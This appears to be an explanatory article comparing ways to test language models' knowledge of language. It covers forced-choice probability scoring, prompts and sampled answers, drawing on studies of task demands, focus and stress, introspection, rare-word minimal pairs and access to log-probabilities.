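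Subramonian and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.95 and restricted each choice to the 50 most probable tokens. These settings could exclude a very improbable pronoun from the generated text even though the forced-choice test still scored it. This may explain some of the conflicts between the two versions, but they didn't vary the settings to check. When Wang and colleagues varied the temperature for survey answers, higher temperatures made the written answers less consistent but reduced refusals and mismatches with the first letter.

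The prompt can matter just as much. In the misgendering study, models were more consistent when the text already contained one more correct use of the person's pronoun. A thousand replies to opening messages without a mistake are therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in the middle of a long conversation, where the prompt includes its earlier replies and any mistakes in them.

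## When is a forced choice still the better test?

A model can have the knowledge a question requires and still generate a wrong answer. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, attribute many such failures to task demands, which are difficulties unrelated to the ability a test is meant to measure. For example, turning the sums in a child's arithmetic test into stories adds a task demand because the child also has to read, whereas using larger numbers only makes the arithmetic harder.

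### Knowing an answer and writing it

Psychologists have long argued about task demands in tests of children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the word, so a researcher who tested only their speech would wrongly conclude that they knew no words. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 children that found the usual pattern of comprehension before production.

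A language model needs no motor control to answer, and it uses the same probabilities to rank given answers as to write its own. But writing the right answer is harder than choosing it, because the answer must be more likely than everything else the model could write, not just the other options in the test. In one of Hu and Frank's puzzles, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model must find the price of the coat. The answer is $1.50, though many people think of $3 first. Suppose a model gives $1.50 a probability of 0.2 and $3 a probability of 0.1, and spreads the rest over other answers. It will always pass a forced-choice test between the two, but plain sampling will produce the right answer only one time in five.

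Hu and Frank gave 13 base models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, puzzles like this one and puzzles about completing a grid of digits. They expected small models to lose the most from having to write the answer. On the digit puzzles, the gap between the two methods shrank as models grew. It also tended to shrink on the price puzzles, but the effect was not statistically significant. The Pythia family showed little change on either kind of puzzle. When Hu and Frank tested a 7-billion-parameter model at ten points in its training, the forced choice showed progress on the digit puzzles earlier than the written answers did.

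The price puzzles also show how a forced choice can overstate a model's ability. The small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they gave much more probability to answers that were neither. The larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. So the small models could score higher than the larger ones without being any better at the puzzle, and for the small models the written answers were probably the fairer test.

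### Asking a model about a sentence

A prompt can also require the model to understand a question about language. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared prompts with probabilities on six models. Three were versions of Google's Flan-T5 with up to 3 billion parameters, and three were OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generation.

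| Task | Material | One of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 384 simple facts and 222 news items | What word is most likely to come next? |
| Choose the more plausible word | 395 pairs, such as an archer releasing an "arrow" or an "interview" | The same question, with both words listed |
| Judge one sentence at a time | 735 grammar pairs | Is this a good sentence of English? |
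| Compare two sentences | The same 735 pairs | Which sentence is better? |

For each task, they used three prompts and also measured the probabilities of the words or sentences directly. The direct method nearly always gave the best results. Prompts that included both sentences of a pair worked better than prompts that included only one, at least for models that scored above chance. The two methods correlated more weakly when the task and its prompt were less like plain next-word prediction.

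A small follow-up in Chinese was a clear exception. When GPT-3.5 compared two sentences, it scored about 80% with prompts and 60% with probabilities. Hu and Levy suspect that a model trained mainly on English needed some Chinese text first to score a Chinese sentence properly.

They concluded that a failure on a prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. Hu and colleagues later gave the example of a model that has learned grammar from text in which the word "grammatical" never appears. That argument still holds, but the ranking of the two methods has not lasted. Hu and Frank found that the disadvantage of prompts on grammar pairs shrank in larger models. Ide and colleagues then raised the base model Qwen2's BLiMP score from 80.4% to 89.0% by asking whether each sentence was acceptable and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

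Probabilities remained useful even with the better prompt. The Yes/No question worked better on subject-verb agreement for most models, but measuring each sentence's probability after a statement that it was acceptable worked better on quantifiers. Combining the two methods by vote raised Qwen2's accuracy to 90.2%.

### A BOOK or a TEACHER

In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) compared the methods on how stress affects meaning, a subject that standard grammar benchmarks leave out. Suppose Mary gave one book to her teacher and one to her friend, and gave nobody anything else.

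- Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK.
- Mary only gave her TEACHER a book.

The first sentence is true because the teacher got only a book, and the second is false because the friend got a book too. Linguists use the term "focus" for the part of a sentence that the stress highlights. In other cases, focus affects only whether a sentence fits the conversation. If someone asks who got the book, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a natural reply, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd one.

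Pasternak wrote 282 pairs covering six patterns of this kind, including sentences with "only", "too" and "usually". Each pair came in eight versions, marking the stress with capitals, underlining, or different codes for bold, italics and emphasis. The 17 models were instruction-tuned, had 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, and came from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families.

The first method, a forced-choice test, compared the probabilities of the two sentences as the model's reply in the given context. The second, a forced-choice prompt, showed both sentences, labelled A and B. The third showed one sentence at a time and asked whether it was acceptable.

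A model may favour the letter A whatever it stands for, so Pasternak ran each forced-choice prompt in both orders and combined the results. In an invented example, a model gives "A" a probability of 0.9 when A is the right sentence and 0.7 when A is the wrong one. It would choose A both times. But it passes, because the combined probability of the two right answers (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27) is higher than that of the two wrong ones (0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07).

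String probabilities beat chance in all 17 models, and in the smaller ones they also beat both kinds of prompt. Forced-choice prompts did better in larger models. Pasternak used two versions of the prompt, and in five of the 34 combinations of model and prompt, the prompt did significantly better than string probabilities. Four of the five involved Gemma 4 models, where the margin was wide. The highest score, 95.3%, came from Gemma 4 31B with a forced-choice prompt.

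Some stress patterns sound more natural than others even without a context, so a model might pass the test without using the context. When Pasternak removed the contexts, the larger models still scored slightly above chance. They did much better with the contexts, so this bias explains only a small part of their success.

### Brackets that nobody uses

Pasternak suggests that string probabilities did worse because chatbots rarely put a word in capitals or bold type without a reason in the conversation. The contexts contained no marking, so both sentences were unlikely replies. In a forced-choice prompt, the marked sentences are part of the input, and the model only has to produce a letter. The two sentences also appear side by side, which makes it clearer what the question is about.

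Because both sentences contain the same marker, its rarity affects the result only if the model is generally less likely to use it in one position than in the other. Suppose the context makes stress on "book" three times as likely as stress on "teacher", but the model is generally five times as likely to put bold type on a word in the position of "teacher". The wrong sentence then gets the higher probability, by 5 to 3, although the model has responded correctly to the context. The preference for "did" over "has" hid the models' sensitivity to the main clause in the same way.

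To test the explanation, Pasternak replaced the usual markers with ten random ones, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday". Models are unlikely to produce such strings unprompted. If the explanation is right, the random markers should worsen results from string probabilities more than results from forced-choice prompts.

The accuracy of string probabilities fell further than that of the forced-choice prompts in nearly every model, and the number of combinations in which the prompt was significantly better rose from five to twelve. The difference remained when Pasternak controlled for the starting score, which was often higher for string probabilities and so left them further to fall. String probabilities still beat chance in every model, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than the use of capitals and bold type.

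The experiment supports the prediction better than it supports the explanation. Random brackets are less likely than bold type in a model's reply, but they are also harder to recognise as stress, and seeing two sentences side by side could help a model recognise them. The one-sentence prompts also put the brackets in the input, yet their accuracy fell to around chance, so having the marking in the input is not enough by itself. A more direct test would use the same marker several times earlier in the conversation, so that it was no longer surprising, and check whether string probabilities then did as well as the side-by-side prompts.

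Instruction tuning may also contribute to Gemma's wide margin. White and Arase tested ordinary grammar pairs, which contain no unusual marking, and the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B still did far better with a prompt than by log-probability. Its log-probability score was 18.5 points below the base model's. Pasternak tested no base models, so the study can't separate the effect of the markers from the effect of instruction tuning.

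### Do prompts measure the same knowledge?

A more accurate method may not better measure the knowledge a model uses when it writes. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked whether a model's answers about sentences reflect its own probabilities. They call this introspection, by analogy with people reporting on their own mental states.

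A correlation between a model's answers and its probabilities isn't enough to show that the model introspects. Two models that have both learned English will agree on most sentences, so one model's answers will also match the other's probabilities. Song and colleagues therefore reasoned that if a model introspects, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained on the same data in a different random order.

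The study tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 grammar pairs, using eight prompts. Some prompts asked the model directly which sentence it was more likely to produce. The main analysis excluded pairs on which nearly all the models agreed, leaving 294.

Both methods were fairly accurate. Prompts were more accurate in models of at least 70 billion parameters, and probabilities were more accurate in smaller ones. But the two methods often disagreed about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only about 0.25. If each method were right on 90% of pairs, they would agree on 82% by chance and on 86.5% with a kappa of 0.25.

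Song and colleagues found no sign of introspection. Among the closely related OLMo models, a model's answers correlated on average at 0.134 with its own probabilities and at 0.145 with those of the other models, and the difference was not statistically significant. A second experiment, on predicting the last word of a sentence, gave the same result even when the text was nonsense and there was no right answer for all the models to share.

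They acknowledge that this is a null result and that larger commercial models might behave differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the wider evidence on introspection as mixed. In one of the positive studies, models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models with the same training did. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), however, argues that a common type of test, in which models classify their own internal states, can't establish that they have special access to those states.

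If Song and colleagues are right, one could dismiss a model's answers to prompts as knowledge *about* language, like knowing a recipe or a chess opening. Pasternak suggests instead that a model may use different knowledge to interpret its input than to produce its output. Prompts would then test something like comprehension, string probabilities would test something like production, and a full account of the model's abilities would need both.

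Pasternak uses "production" to mean the probabilities a model assigns to given strings. Hu and Frank use it to mean the answers a model writes, which they contrast with choosing between given strings by probability. A forced-choice test therefore measures production in Pasternak's sense but is an alternative to it in Hu and Frank's.

Pasternak's interpretation is reasonable, but the experiments don't show that it is correct. A model could also pass by applying an explicit rule about "only" and stress, even to brackets it had never seen. Pasternak suggests prompts that don't ask for judgments about language. For example, a researcher could present "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" and ask whether Mary's friend got a book. The model would have to use the stress to answer, without deciding whether the sentence was acceptable.

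### Words a model would hardly ever write

The stronger reason to use fixed pairs is that the researcher can decide exactly what to test. White and Arase rebuilt all 67 parts of BLiMP with common, rare and very rare words, making 67,000 pairs at each frequency level and keeping the grammatical contrast the same. The accuracy of seven base models was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower with very rare words than with common ones.

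Accuracy fell much more than average on two sets of passive sentences, by about 10 and 14 points. One pair contrasts "Splicers weren't readjusted" with "Splicers weren't flounced". To get it right, a model has to know that people can readjust something but can't flounce it. It would be very hard to check for this knowledge in sampled text, because a model might never write about a splicer, let alone use both verbs in the passive.

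The same applies to any rare construction. Finding a single case could take thousands of sampled responses. A minimal pair tests the construction immediately, although the result doesn't show how often the model would use it.

Controlling the words doesn't guarantee good items. When three native speakers judged a sample from the parts of the test where models' performance had declined, they couldn't decide on 15.6% of the pairs with common words and 32.5% of those with very rare words. They also said more often than before that they didn't know a word. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore come from sentences that people also find unclear.

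Fixed pairs also suit models that can't yet answer questions. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) uses Romanian pairs to compare small models trained from scratch. Such a model may learn some grammar long before it can follow an instruction to choose A or B.

Scoring also takes little compute. Katz estimates that a model might generate 50 to 100 tokens of reasoning before it answers a yes-or-no question, whereas a researcher can read the probabilities of both answers after the model processes the question once. To compare whole sentences, the model processes each sentence once. Writing the pairs can take much more time and money. Tang and Qu note that minimal-pair tests now cover more than a hundred languages, but that checking the labels with native speakers is slow and expensive, and suitable judges are hard to find for languages with few resources.

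### Getting the probabilities

A forced-choice test requires the probability a model assigns to a sentence the researcher supplies. Anyone can compute this for an open model, but companies decide whether their commercial models provide it. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI removed access to these probabilities for one GPT-3.5 model two days before a conference accepted their paper.

Some commercial services return log-probabilities only for the tokens that the model generates. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, describes this limit in the company's chat interface. With these log-probabilities, a tester can compare the letters A and B after a prompt but can't score two given sentences.

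Even these figures are not always available. Another forum discussion, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes a GPT-5 series error message saying that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. The post *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports that those two models did return them with reasoning turned off. On Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* reports that neither model returns them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. These posts all concern models older than GPT-6 and Gemini 4, and access can change with each release, so a researcher has to check the model in question.

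A researcher who can't see a model's probabilities can still give it a forced-choice prompt and record the letter it writes, which Li and Kim count as an advantage of prompts. But the letter gives less information than the probabilities would. The imaginary model that gave "A" a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.7 in the other would usually write "A" both times, which looks like a tie. Asking it 100 times in each order would reveal the difference but take 200 requests instead of two.
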